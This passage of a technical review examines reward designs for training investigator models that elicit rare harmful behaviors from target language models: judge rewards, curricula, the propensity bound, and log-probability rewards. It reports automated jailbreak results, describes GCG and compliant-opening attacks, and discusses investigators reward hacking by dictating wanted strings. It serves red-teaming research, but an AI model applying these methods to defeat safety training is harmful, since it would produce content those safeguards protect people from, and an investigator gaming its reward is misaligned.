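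The selected investigator succeeded with 85 percent of its prompts on the goals it had trained on, up from about 34 percent before training. Qwen3-235B judged these attempts with the same rubrics used for the training reward. On six unseen goals, where garak's detectors measured success, the rate rose from about 21 to 29 percent. An investigator trained against Qwen3-8B reached 38 percent on the unseen goals.

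The gain on unseen goals is more important because it shows that the investigator learned something that carries over to new goals and to a scorer it never trained on. It is also much smaller, at 8 points instead of 51 for the selected investigator. One likely reason is that the goals were unfamiliar. Success on some of them peaked early in training, which suggests that the investigator was overfitting to the training goals. Another likely reason is the change of scorer. On some unseen goals, both the trained and untrained models scored zero because the generated inputs had drifted away from what the detector measured. The experiment changed the goals and the scorer together, so it can't separate these explanations.

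Padmakumar and colleagues found little reward hacking in this setup, which they attribute to the varied inputs and rubrics. Their earlier investigators, which trained on one goal with a detector as the reward, exploited the reward more often.

The training goals were also fairly easy. A third of prompts succeeded at the start, so if every goal were equally hard, about 96 percent of groups of eight prompts would contain both successes and failures. A yes-or-no verdict works well under those conditions. The results are weak evidence about behaviors that appear once in many thousands of attempts.

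### When every attempt fails

Defenders of the direct judge reward concede that the investigator can't learn from a yes-or-no verdict when no sampled response succeeds. A more accurate judge doesn't help, because zero is the correct score for every attempt. If a behavior appears once in 10,000 attempts, the researcher must sample and judge 10,000 target responses on average to see it once.

Partial credit helps only if some failures score higher than others. Burzyński and colleagues used a strict judge that gives graded scores, but it gives both a refusal and a vague answer zero. They tested the direct reward on eight difficult behaviors, four for each of two open models, Gemma-4-31B and gpt-oss-120b. Each lightly fine-tuned investigator trained on one behavior. No investigator succeeded against Gemma, whether or not the model reasoned before answering. Against gpt-oss-120b, the direct reward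 worked for only one of the four behaviors, with an average single-attempt success rate of 16 percent.

Burzyński and colleagues made the test deliberately hard, choosing these behaviors because a lightly fine-tuned investigator had never elicited them in thousands of attempts. The result confirms that the direct reward works poorly when the investigator starts with no successes, but it doesn't show how often researchers will face that situation.

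Training on several behaviors at once can help, perhaps because the investigator succeeds first on the easier ones and what it learns carries over to the harder ones. An investigator trained on eight related behaviors succeeded on 56 percent of single attempts at 39 other behaviors when the target was gpt-oss-120b. Against Gemma, the average was only 7 percent, and two of the three training runs had almost no success.

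Another option is to keep the judge's score as the reward but start with an easier target. Burzyński and colleagues fine-tuned a version of the target that rarely refuses, then created intermediate versions by scaling down the change to its weights. The investigator starts with the most compliant version. Each time the average score in a group reaches a set threshold, training moves to a slightly more resistant version, until it reaches the original target.

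This curriculum produced successes on all eight behaviors where the direct reward mostly failed. Average single-attempt success rates ranged from 26 to 61 percent against gpt-oss-120b and from below 1 to 50 percent against Gemma, where some training runs still produced no successes. For investigators trained on several behaviors, the curriculum raised the success rate on unfamiliar behaviors from 7 to 44 percent against Gemma but made little difference against gpt-oss-120b, where the rate was 54 percent.

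The curriculum shows that a judge's score can guide an investigator to very rare behaviors if the early targets are easy enough. But the researcher must be able to modify the target's weights, so the method loses the main practical advantage of the direct judge reward, which needs only an ordinary API.

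## The case for combining judge scores with model probabilities

When a target shows a behavior once in 10,000 responses, the direct judge reward provides almost no training signal. A curriculum gets around this by training on easier targets first. The propensity bound (PRBO) keeps the original target but scores responses sampled from a proposal distribution, usually a steered version of the target that shows the behavior much more often. Using those scores alone would train the investigator to write prompts that work on the steered version, so PRBO also lowers the reward when the original target is much less likely than the proposal distribution to produce the same response.

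Transluce introduced PRBO in June 2025, in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*. A summary of the study on 3Blue1Brown's recruitment page, *3b1b Talent*, describes PRBO as a lower bound on how often and how much a model's responses satisfy criteria written in ordinary language.

### Deriving the bound

Let p(y | x) be the target's probability of writing the response y after the prompt x, q(y | x) the proposal's probability of writing it, and S(x, y) the judge's score. PRBO starts from a number that measures how strongly a prompt tends to bring out the behavior:

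propensity(x) = log E_p[ exp(λ S(x, y)) ]

E_p is the average over responses sampled from the target. The exponential counts high-scoring responses more heavily, and the weight λ sets how much more. With λ at 10, a response that scores 1 counts about 22,000 times as much as one that scores 0, so even a rare high-scoring response noticeably changes the average.

Estimating this average from the target's own responses would bring back the original problem, because a few hundred samples usually contain no success. But the average can be rewritten as an average over the proposal's responses, by multiplying and dividing each term by q:

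E_p[ exp(λS) ] = Σ q × (p ÷ q) × exp(λS) = E_q[ exp(λS + log p − log q) ]

This holds as long as the proposal can produce every response that the target can. (If it misses some, the right-hand side is too small, which does no harm to a lower bound.)

Jensen's inequality then says that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. For the numbers 1 and 100, for example, the log of the average is 3.92 and the average of the logs is 2.30. Applied here, it gives the propensity bound:

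log E_p[ exp(λS(x, y)) ] ≥ E_q[ λS(x, y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x) ]

In training, the researcher samples a response from the proposal for each prompt, and the quantity in the right-hand brackets is the prompt's reward.

The term λS rewards responses that show the behavior. The term log p(y | x) lowers the reward for responses that the target is unlikely to write. On its own, it would also penalize variety, since any one wording out of thousands has a low probability. Subtracting log q(y | x) offsets this, because a proposal that spreads its probability over thousands of wordings gives each of them a low probability too. The combined correction, log p(y | x) − log q(y | x), is zero when the target and the proposal are equally likely to write a response. Its average over the proposal's responses is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the proposal from the target, so it is never positive.

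The gap between the two sides of the inequality is also a Kullback–Leibler divergence, this time between the proposal and the distribution

p*(y | x) = p(y | x) × exp(λS(x, y)) ÷ E_p[ exp(λS) ]

The bound is therefore tight (its two sides are equal) when the proposal is p*, the target's own distribution reweighted toward responses that score well. An ideal proposal shows the behavior in the same ways and proportions as the target would. Researchers can't sample from p* directly when the behavior is rare, so they have to approximate it.

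### A worked example

Suppose the target shows a behavior with probability 0.001 after some prompt, always in the same response. The judge gives that response 1 and every other response 0, and λ is 10. If a researcher samples 128 responses from the target, the chance that none of them shows the behavior is 0.999¹²⁸, or about 0.88, and in that case the direct judge reward would be zero.

A proposal that always produces the one response that shows the behavior has a log q of zero, so its reward is 10 + log 0.001 = 3.09. The propensity is log(0.999 + 0.001 × e¹⁰) = 3.14, so the bound is nearly tight. The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities.

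| Probability of the behavior | Chance that 128 direct samples miss it | PRBO | Propensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.9999 | −3.82 | 0.02 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 1.16 |
| 0.001 | 0.88 | 3.09 | 3.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.28 | 5.39 | 5.40 |

Each tenfold increase in the behavior's probability adds 2.30 to the reward, whatever the starting probability. PRBO is called a dense reward because every prompt gets an informative value, whereas a sparse reward is zero for almost every prompt. The top row also shows that a bound can be useful for training without being tight. When the probability is one in a million, the propensity barely changes between prompts, but PRBO still gives a better prompt a higher reward.

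Tightness matters more when a researcher wants to make a claim about the target. With scores of 0 and 1, the inequality can be rearranged into a guarantee about the behavior's probability:

probability ≥ (exp(PRBO) − 1) ÷ (exp(λ) − 1)

A PRBO of 3.09 implies a probability of at least 0.00095, close to the true 0.001. The one-in-a-million behavior's PRBO of −3.82 gives no useful lower bound, because the right-hand side is negative. Raising λ to 20 would increase that PRBO to 6.18 and give a lower bound only slightly below the true probability. In practice, the researcher has to estimate PRBO from a limited number of responses, so the bound is subject to sampling error. It also depends on how accurately the judge scores those responses.

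### Both simpler rewards as special cases

If the researcher uses the target as its own proposal, p and q are the same and the correction disappears, leaving λ times the average score. This is the direct judge reward multiplied by a constant. It is still a valid lower bound but a very loose one for rare behaviors. In the example it equals 0.01, while the propensity is 3.14.

At the other extreme, the proposal always produces the same text y, chosen in advance. If the judge's score for y doesn't depend on the prompt x, only log p(y | x) varies with the prompt, so PRBO equals the log-probability reward plus a constant.

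Useful proposals lie between these extremes. In the earlier example, one prompt made a target state a misconception every time, but in 10,000 equally likely wordings, while another produced the chosen wording only half the time. The log-probability reward was −9.2 for the first prompt and −0.7 for the second. A proposal that spreads evenly over the 10,000 wordings also has a log q of −9.2 for each, so the correction is zero and the first prompt scores the full 10. For the second prompt, a proposal that always writes the chosen wording gives a correction of −0.7 and a score of 9.3. PRBO therefore ranks the two prompts correctly, as long as the proposal suits each of them.

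### How a poor proposal fails

A proposal can miss most of the ways the behavior appears. Suppose again that the behavior has probability 0.001, now divided equally among 10,000 wordings. A proposal that covers all of them gives the same 3.09 as before. One that covers only 100 gives −1.51, and one that covers a single wording gives −6.12, although the target behaves identically in all three cases. This shortfall varies between prompts, so an investigator can raise its reward by finding prompts that bring out the wordings the proposal covers, without making the behavior more common. A shortfall that was the same for every prompt wouldn't matter much, because GRPO subtracts the group's average.

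A proposal can also generate responses that are improbable under the target. Small differences at each token add up. If the target gives every token 10 percent less probability than the proposal does, the correction for a 200-token response is −21.1. A perfect score adds only 10 when λ is 10, so the total is −11.1. An unrelated, harmless prompt, to which the target and the proposal respond in the same way, has a correction of zero and a total of 0, so training would move the investigator away from the behavior.

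Research on estimating the probability of rare events has faced both problems. Its standard method, importance sampling, draws responses from a proposal distribution q and weights each one that shows the behavior by p(y | x) ÷ q(y | x). The average of the weighted results is an unbiased estimate of the behavior's probability. PRBO takes the logarithm of the same ratio, which prevents one response with an enormous weight from dominating the result but makes the estimate too low on average.

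Angell, Singhal and colleagues' *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) shows how well this can work when the proposal is good. They sampled five chat models 10,000 times on each of 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1 8B always wrote its most likely next token, it gave a harmful response to 1.6 percent of the requests. With 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74 percent. A judge's rare false positives add up over so many samples, so the 74 percent figure is stronger evidence that single samples miss a lot than of how much they miss.

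Angell and colleagues generated proposals by activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations to shift what it writes. Their estimates matched those from repeated sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas direct sampling would produce no instances 95 percent of the time. Both methods used the same judge, so the comparison tests the sampling but not the judge's accuracy.

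The best proposal for their purpose is the target's distribution restricted to harmful responses, which is what p* approaches when the judge answers yes or no and λ is large. They moved their steered models closer to it in two ways:

- **Mixing** averages the steered model's next-token probabilities with the target's, so the proposal never rules out anything that the target might write.
- **Switching** uses the steered model for the opening tokens and then lets the target finish the response.

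Switching would suit PRBO particularly well because p and q are identical after the switch, so the remaining tokens add nothing to the correction, however long the response is.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes a less visible danger. Training a proposal to show the behavior more often can concentrate it on a few responses that are easy to find. Suppose a behavior appears in wording A with probability 0.0009 and in wording B with probability 0.0001, but the proposal writes B almost every time and A only once in 10,000 samples. Nearly every sample gives an estimate of 0.0001. A researcher who draws 1,000 samples has a 90 percent chance of never seeing A and therefore reporting a tenth of the true value. The samples would look reassuringly consistent because they would all have the same weight. PRBO with λ at 10 would be about 0.79,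 the same as if A did not exist.

Their method trains the proposal by changing the target's weights. Training pushes the proposal toward the behavior while keeping it close to the original model, and the second pressure is strengthened when the importance weights become too uneven. The method worked much better than direct sampling on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as one in a billion. For the rarest group, it was over 800 times as efficient on average, with training included. However, the models were small (about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters), and the rarest group contained only simple events, defined by whether certain tokens appear. Behaviors that only a judge can recognize are harder to check in this way.

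Yang and colleagues also point out that Angell and colleagues need examples of the behavior to build their proposals, and collecting those examples may itself be a rare-event problem. Researchers who use PRBO face the same difficulty, because they need a steered model that shows the behavior before the reward can guide an investigator toward it.

Choosing a good proposal is even harder with an investigator, because it keeps writing new prompts. Angell and colleagues selected one steered model for all their requests, but they found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. A proposal that fits the investigator's early prompts may fit its later ones badly. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) addresses a related problem, in which the model changes during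 fine-tuning. Its method trains the proposal alongside the model so that it keeps finding undesired outputs. For an investigator, a trained proposal would instead have to adapt to the changing prompts.

*BLOOM-WILT* addresses plausibility by steering the target's output while the target writes, using the probabilities the target assigns after a prompt that asks for the behavior. Among continuations that are equally likely without that prompt, it favors those that show the behavior. An auditor model also revises its conversational strategy between rounds. The combination did better than an ordinary auditor in 30 of 32 pairings of target and behavior, and its outputs were no less probable. In one pairing, the average presence of the behavior rose from 51 to 100 percent. Because the target was steered, that figure isn't the rate at which an ordinary user would see the behavior. PRBO's log q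 term is meant to account for this difference.

### Adding the target's own response

Once an investigator starts to succeed, the target's own responses become informative, and a reward based only on the proposal ignores them. In September 2025, Transluce introduced a combined version that samples one response from each source, y_q from the proposal and y_p from the target. As Burzyński and colleagues write it, the reward is

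max{ λS(x, y_q) + log p(y_q | x) − log q(y_q | x), λS(x, y_p) } − log 2

The second entry has no correction because the target is its own proposal there. If the proposal's response scores −11.1, as in the example of the implausible proposal, but the target's own response shows the behavior, the reward is 10 − 0.69 = 9.31.

Subtracting log 2 from the larger entry keeps the result a lower bound. The exponential of each entry is an unbiased estimate of E_p[exp(λS)], so the average of the two exponentials is also unbiased. Half of the larger exponential can't exceed that average, and its logarithm is the larger entry minus log 2. By Jensen's inequality, this logarithm is, on average, no greater than the propensity. The constant doesn't affect GRPO training as long as every prompt in a group receives it.

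The combined version takes more compute per prompt because it requires two responses and two judge scores, and both models have to compute the probability of the proposal's response. Like the log-probability reward, it requires access to the target's probabilities.

### Transluce's studies

In the June 2025 study, Transluce used PRBO to train investigators against the open-weight models Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, with the requirement that prompts be realistic. According to 3Blue1Brown, the investigators found previously unknown behaviors of concern, including models that encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming messages. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce says sparse rewards were the reason for building PRBO, but she gives no success rates comparing it with the direct judge reward.

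In its September 2025 study, *Automatically Jailbreaking Frontier Language Models with Investigator Agents*, Transluce trained investigators jointly on 48 behaviors that safety training is supposed to prevent. Burzyński and colleagues report that the study covered both PRBO and the direct judge reward, and that Transluce also considered combining rewards from several target models.

Transluce hypothesized that a set of related behaviors can form a natural curriculum, in which the easier ones prepare the investigator for the harder ones. If so, training with the direct reward may depend less on a proposal when it includes some easy behaviors.

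The choice of reward might also affect how well prompts transfer to other models. The direct reward gives full credit to any prompt that works on the training target, even one that relies on a peculiarity of that model. PRBO rewards prompts that make the proposal's responses likely, which might favor more general strategies. This is conjecture, since Burzyński and colleagues tried each investigator only on the model it had trained against.

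### An independent test

Burzyński and colleagues (October 2026) compared PRBO with their curriculum and the direct reward. They changed several things from Transluce's September version:

| | Transluce, September 2025 | Burzyński and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Target with the start of its reasoning written for it | Target fine-tuned to refuse rarely |
| Prompts per group | 128 | 64 |
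| Groups per update, several behaviors | 8 | 4 |
| Tokens counted in the correction | Up to 64 | All |

The update to the investigator thus used 256 prompts instead of 1,024. A separate judge also checked each prompt, and any that failed received the lowest possible score but kept their correction.

Training on eight behaviors at once went well. These are the average single-attempt success rates on 39 behaviors that the investigators had not trained on, with three runs for each entry:

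| Target | Direct judge reward | PRBO | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 7% | 60% | 44% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56% | 63% | 54% |

PRBO had the highest average on both targets, and every PRBO run succeeded on at least half of its attempts, even though the direct reward had the advantage of starting from an investigator already fine-tuned to stop refusing. PRBO's lead was large only against Gemma, where the direct reward mostly failed. Against gpt-oss-120b, where the investigator trained with the direct reward succeeded often enough to learn, PRBO led by about 6 points.

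The results were very different when each investigator trained on a single difficult behavior. Burzyński and colleagues tested 12 combinations of target and behavior, counting Gemma with and without reasoning as separate targets. PRBO's average single-attempt success rate was 10 percent in one combination and essentially zero in the other 11. The curriculum did better than PRBO in all 12.

In most of these runs (40 of 48 single-behavior runs with PRBO, counting some extra combinations), the investigator never stopped refusing to write prompts. Burzyński and colleagues therefore took one behavior on which PRBO had failed and started from an investigator that had already learned not to refuse. The refusals disappeared, but only one of three runs had any success, at 8 percent of attempts. Increasing the group from 64 prompts to 256 didn't help, so neither refusals nor small groups fully explain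 the failure.

These rates count only responses that meet all six of the rubric's criteria, so they leave out partial progress. On the four behaviors chosen for gpt-oss-120b, between 18 and 98 percent of PRBO's attempts met at least one criterion, and between 1 and 74 percent met at least three. With the direct reward, no response met even one criterion for three of the four behaviors. PRBO guided its investigators toward these behaviors, but the responses they elicited were incomplete.

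Before the main experiments, Burzyński and colleagues searched for good settings on one further behavior, with Gemma as the target. They tried both versions of the bound, varying λ from 0.9 to 2.5. The original version never succeeded. The combined version succeeded on 20 percent of attempts with λ at 1.1, 1 percent at 1.3, and none at the other values. They also tried a rule from Transluce's released code that uses the combined reward only when the target's own response scores above a threshold. No value of λ worked with that rule.

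They used the winning settings from then on. The search shows that PRBO was hard to tune for this behavior, but it can't show that 1.1 is better than 1.3. The 20 percent appears to come from a single training run, and their later runs varied a lot with the random seed.

The size of the correction may be part of the reason. With scores from 0 to 100 and λ at 1.1, a perfect response earns 110, and each of the six criteria is worth about 18. Burzyński and colleagues added up the correction over the whole response, so in a response of 1,000 tokens it cancels the entire 110 if the target gives each token, on average, about 10 percent less probability than the proposal does. An investigator that refuses to write a prompt avoids this penalty, since the target and the proposal probably respond to a refusal in much the same way. An incomplete answer could also earn more than a complete one if the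 target gives the missing details a low enough probability.

Transluce's limit of 64 tokens makes the correction far smaller for long responses. To cancel 110 within 64 tokens, the target would have to give each token less than a fifth of the probability that the proposal gives it. The tokens left out would have lowered the reward on average, so the reward is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the propensity unless the target itself writes the rest of the response, as in switching. The search over settings did not vary this limit, so the explanation remains untested.

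## Whether a high probability shows that the behavior was elicited

The log-probability reward measures exactly how likely a model is to produce a given string, but researchers usually use the string as a proxy for a behavior. A prompt can make the string likely for an uninteresting reason, such as telling the model to copy it. The string may also be only the start of a response, and the rest may not show the behavior. Li and colleagues ran into both problems while training their investigators, and some of their longer runs ended in gibberish.

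### Prompts that dictate the wanted text

Some DPO runs mainly taught the investigator to write prompts that repeat the wanted string. For a web passage about red pandas, for example, the supervised investigator wrote a general introduction to the animal, while the DPO investigator wrote out most of the passage almost word for word, so the base model only had to repeat it. For harmful strings, every example prompt that Li and colleagues print contains the full string and an instruction to reply with it. Training also made the prompts more alike. Their entropy, a measure of variety, fell from 0.90 to 0.40 on the web passages and from 0.35 to 0.11 on the harmful strings.

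The reward favors dictation because it counts only how likely the string is after the prompt, and language models are very good at copying text. Suppose the string has ten tokens. A dictating prompt gives each token a probability of 0.99, and a prompt that describes a natural situation gives each one 0.6. The researcher can also subtract a fluency cost, which is the prompt's own negative log-probability as text multiplied by a weight. (The unit is the nat, used for natural logarithms.)

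| | Dictating prompt | Natural situation |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the string | −0.10 | −5.11 |
| Fluency cost of the prompt | 40 nats | 35 nats |
| Total with a weight of 0.1 | −4.10 | −8.61 |
| Total with a weight of 1 | −40.10 | −40.11 |

With a weight of 0.1, which Li and colleagues used for the web passages, the dictation prompt still scores about 4.5 higher. The natural prompt scores higher only once the weight is just above 1. A weight of 1 corresponds to the exact Bayesian posterior, so an investigator that exactly matched the posterior would write the two prompts about equally often. But the natural prompt may be more useful to find, since it produces the string about once in 165 responses without asking for it.

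The reward may not be the only reason an investigator copies the target string into its prompts. An investigator trained on strings always has the target string in its input, and models tend to reuse text from their input. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes attacker models whose instructions included a target string. Some of them copied it into most of their prompts, although they were following written instructions and were not trained on the target model's probabilities. Removing the string from the instructions raised the success rate against one model, Granite 3.3 8B, from 81.2 to 98.7 percent. Copying therefore made those attackers less effective, whereas a log-probability reward encourages it.

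### Compliant openings with nothing harmful after them

For harmful behaviors, Li and colleagues used a compliant opening line as the wanted string, following a common practice in jailbreak research. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) explains the reasoning behind it. A language model chooses each token in light of the ones before it, so a response that begins by complying will tend to continue that way. The chance of the behavior after a prompt x has two parts:

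P(behavior | x) = P(opening | x) × P(behavior | x, opening) + P(behavior without the opening | x)

The log-probability reward raises only the first factor, P(opening | x). An investigator can raise it by prompting the target to start with the opening line, as the printed example from DPO does. The target can follow that instruction without writing anything harmful.

Li and colleagues call this reward hacking and add a judge to reduce it. After each prompt, the target writes up to 256 tokens, and a Llama-3.1 8B model rates the response from 1 to 10 for harmfulness. The judge's instructions include examples of responses that start by complying but continue harmlessly, which are rated 2.

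This repair adopts much of what supporters of the direct judge reward favor. The opening's probability still helps the investigator tell early prompts apart, but the judge now decides whether a response counts, so its mistakes can mislead training. Scoring each prompt also requires generating a response. Li and colleagues report no run without the judge, so its contribution is unknown.

Even with the judge, a high probability doesn't seem to have always meant that the behavior was elicited. An investigator with 1 billion parameters raised the opening's average log-probability to −0.0019, a probability of about 99.8 percent (or slightly less for the whole line, if the figure is an average per token), but the GPT-4 grader counted only 84 percent of the behaviors as successes. An investigator of the same size trained on exact strings reached a nearly identical log-probability, −0.0016, and succeeded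 on 100 percent. The reward was just as high in both cases, but the string itself was the target only in the second.

### Gibberish after too many rounds

The gibberish is less directly connected to the reward, which fell when the gibberish appeared. Li and colleagues suspect that the prompts used for DPO training had too little variety. By that stage, the two prompts in a pair might give the string probabilities of 0.998 and 0.999. DPO still treats the higher-scoring prompt as the preferred one, so further updates may reinforce accidental differences in wording.

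The reward also does nothing to keep prompts readable. In later experiments, Li and colleagues penalized strategies that the investigator had already found. Some of the prompts printed in the paper then trailed off into repeated words, but the investigators still succeeded on 95 to 98 percent of the harmful strings.

### Does a likelier opening bring more success?

*AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) directly tested the link between an opening's probability and the behavior. The study used GCG to make a stock opening more likely on four chat models from 2023 and 2024, then labeled 800 responses by hand. About 90 percent of the attempts failed. Where GCG had made the opening more probable, the models refused outright less often but gave more responses that were incomplete, off topic or unrealistic, and the failure rate stayed above 80 percent.

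They also wrote the opening into the target's response and let the target continue. This sets P(opening | x) to 1, so any remaining failures must come from the text after it. Outright refusals disappeared, but the other failures remained common, so on these models the opening was a poor proxy for the behavior even when its probability was 1.

Zhu and colleagues then looked for better openings. They had models with little safety training write candidates and used two measurements to choose among them. The first was how often the target gave a harmful response when it continued from the candidate, according to a judge that read 25 continuations. The second was the probability the target assigned to the candidate before any optimization. The table shows the success rates when GCG could add 20 or 40 tokens to the request. The longer additions generally made the openings more probable.

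| Target | Stock opening, 20 tokens | Stock opening, 40 tokens | Selected opening, 20 tokens | Selected opening, 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 13.0% | 26.1% | 24.0% | 38.6% |
| Llama-3 8B | 12.8% | 16.4% | 54.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 16.8% | 16.5% | 45.0% | 53.5% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 11.2% | 9.5% | 42.0% | 51.0% |

On the three newer models, extra optimization gained 9 to 15 points for a selected opening and almost nothing for the stock opening. When GCG generated the entire prompt, the selected opening raised success on Llama-3 from 14 to 80 percent. The same judge chose the openings and measured success, which may inflate these results, but the selected openings also did better according to three other judges.

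The probability of a text can be a good reward if the text is well chosen, but the choice depended on a judge reading what came after each candidate. Using the judge before training instead of during it prevents an investigator from optimizing against it, but the judge's mistakes still affect the result.

Other methods use the judge at different stages. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) samples new target texts from the model in every round and scores them on several criteria, including relevance and harmfulness. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) searches using the probability of a fixed text, then has a judge check the best candidates, because a model can produce the desired opening and then refuse in the next sentence.

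A low probability can mislead as much as a high one. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) measured the probability that different models assigned to a stock opening after a request to write a blog post. The probabilities varied widely, and were extremely low for several versions with extra safety training, even though the request was harmless. The opening's probability therefore partly measures a model's style. A researcher who used it to compare two models could mistake an unusual way of starting a reply for resistance to the behavior.

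### Replacing the opening with a judged response

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, kept the search method and changed only what it optimized. Their new objective raises the probability of sampled responses that a judge scores as more harmful than the others and lowers the probability of the rest. On 200 harmful behaviors, the success rate of GCG changed as follows:

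| Target | Fixed opening | Judged responses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% |

In one attack on Gemma 1.1 7B, the fixed-opening search raised the opening's probability above 60 percent, but the model completed the response harmlessly. In an attack that used judged responses, the opening became more probable at first, then less probable after the model's most likely response turned harmful. An investigator rewarded for the opening's probability would have received less reward as the attack improved. This is only one example, but it shows that the opening's probability and the attack's success can move in opposite directions.

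The same judge guided the GCG search and measured its success, so some of the improvement may come from exploiting the judge. Geisler and colleagues also tried a second search method, using one judge during the search and another to measure success. This method gained 5 to 30 points, compared with 9 to 38 for GCG, and raised the success rate on Llama 3 8B from 57 to 69 percent. The advantage is therefore real on most of these models but may be smaller than the figures in the table.

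Geisler and colleagues still include the opening among the responses they try to make likely. A safety-trained model rarely writes anything harmful at the start of a search, so the opening guides the search until the model produces a success for the judge to reward.

These experiments are good evidence about what the reward measures. They are weaker evidence about how a trained investigator would exploit it, because they optimized one prompt at a time and didn't train an investigator.

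### Evidence beyond jailbreaks

*BLOOM-WILT* includes a search that adds text to a simulated user's message to make a fixed response showing the behavior more probable. The search averages the log-probability over the response's first 150 tokens, which cover much more than an opening line. For encouragement of self-harm by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, a judge's average rating of how strongly the behavior appeared was 31.7 percent with the search and 23.5 percent with one ordinary attempt per scenario. Keeping the best of eight ordinary attempts reached 51.0 percent and took about the same computing time as the search.

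Raising the probability helped a little, but less than making repeated attempts and keeping the best one. The comparison is biased toward repeated attempts, because the judge that picked the best attempt also gave the final rating. The judge gave lower ratings when the simulated user directly asked for the behavior, so dictating it would have gained little.

*AgentHabit* (2026) studied how AI agents handle everyday tasks, including habits such as using decorative symbols. For each question, it measured the probability that a model gave to a written definition of each possible habit. The most probable definition matched the agent's most common observed behavior in 28.3 percent of cases, averaged over four models. The same models' multiple-choice answers matched it in 45.7 percent. An agent would not naturally write a definition while doing a task, so this result is mainly a reason not to use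 a description of a behavior as the wanted text.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) argues that the probabilities a model gives to several candidate responses in realistic scenarios reflect its behavior better than its answers to personality questionnaires do. But nobody had optimized those scenarios to raise the probability of a particular response. A measure that is informative on ordinary prompts can stop being informative once an investigator is trained to increase it.

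### Whether dictation counts as a finding

Li and colleagues call repetition "one valid strategy", and it is valid for testing some claims. If a developer claims that a model will never write a certain threat, a prompt that makes the model write it disproves the claim, even if the prompt contains the threat. The harmful-strings test measures whether a model can be made to write particular strings, so an investigator's success counts even if its prompt gives the model the string to repeat.

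The objection is that such a prompt reveals very little about ordinary use. A target that produces a misconception when instructed to would probably produce the correct fact when instructed to as well, so its output doesn't show which one it tends to give users. The natural prompt in the ten-token example elicits the string far less often, but it does reveal something about that particular string.

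Scoring responses with a rubric doesn't remove the problem, because the prompt can supply the behavior itself. In Li and colleagues' tests on disordered behavior, one printed prompt asks the target to rewrite a first-person passage by someone who can't throw things away. The target's response shows the trait because the passage already did. Their examples for misconceptions are more informative. In one, the prompt asks which cues matadors use to provoke a bull, and the target suggests that the cape's color helps stimulate a charge. In another, a user claims to be turning into a vampire and the target plays along, which could be a false belief or just fiction.

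Whether dictation counts as elicitation thus depends on what the researcher wants to learn. For the rare failures in ordinary use that Jones and colleagues worry about, the objection is convincing, and a high log-probability is not enough to show that the behavior was elicited.

### An experiment that would settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would test whether prompts with higher log-probability rewards make the behavior more common, and whether this holds as training continues. It would include both harmless behaviors, such as stating a misconception, and behaviors that safety training is meant to prevent. For each behavior, researchers would train some investigators on the probability of a stock opening, a selected opening and a full response, and others on a direct judge reward, using the same amount of compute.

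Researchers would save prompts from every stage of training and sample about 1,000 responses to each. If a prompt elicits the behavior 1 percent of the time, 1,000 samples give a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. People who don't know which reward produced a prompt would label some of the responses to check a judge that wasn't used in training. These labelers would also mark prompts that state or request the behavior, so that the results can be compared with and without those prompts.

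The reward is a sound measure of the behavior if ranking prompts by log-probability still matches ranking them by measured frequency late in training, even after excluding prompts that dictate the string. If the rankings match for early prompts but not for late ones, the investigator has learned to raise the string's probability without eliciting the behavior more often. Zhu and colleagues' 800 labeled responses come closest to this test, but they cover only harmful requests, and the prompts came from GCG rather than a trained investigator.

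## Whether a judge stays reliable when an investigator is trained against it

A judge that reads the target's whole response avoids the problems of rewarding a stock opening, but it also makes mistakes. Early in training, nearly all of an investigator's attempts fail, so even a fairly accurate judge can give most of its rewards to failed attempts.

Suppose an investigator makes 10,000 attempts and 1 percent of them truly elicit the behavior. The judge recognizes 90 percent of the successes and wrongly passes 5 percent of the failures. It then rewards 90 successes and 495 failures, so only about 15 percent of the rewarded attempts are real. In general,

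real share of rewarded attempts = s × r ÷ [s × r + (1 − s) × f]

where s is the share of attempts that succeed, r is the share of successes that the judge recognizes, and f is the false-positive rate, the share of failures that the judge passes. The table keeps r at 90 percent.

| True success rate | Real share if f is 5% | Real share if f is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 15% | 65% |
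| 10% | 67% | 95% |
| 34% | 90% | 99% |

In the example, cutting the judge's false-positive rate to 0.5 percent would raise the share of outputs marked as successes that really are successes from 15 to 65 percent, whereas recognizing every success would raise it only to 17 percent.

Padmakumar and colleagues started roughly at the bottom row, with about a third of prompts succeeding before training. That may be one reason they saw little reward hacking, although their starting rate also came from a judge.

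In GRPO, false positives can make the investigator learn from groups that contain no successes. With the example's numbers, a group of 64 prompts has about a 44 percent chance of containing a success that the judge rewards, and about a 96 percent chance of containing a failure that it rewards. The investigator would learn nothing from a group without a success if the judge were perfect, but this judge usually rewards at least one failure in such a group, and the investigator learns from that.

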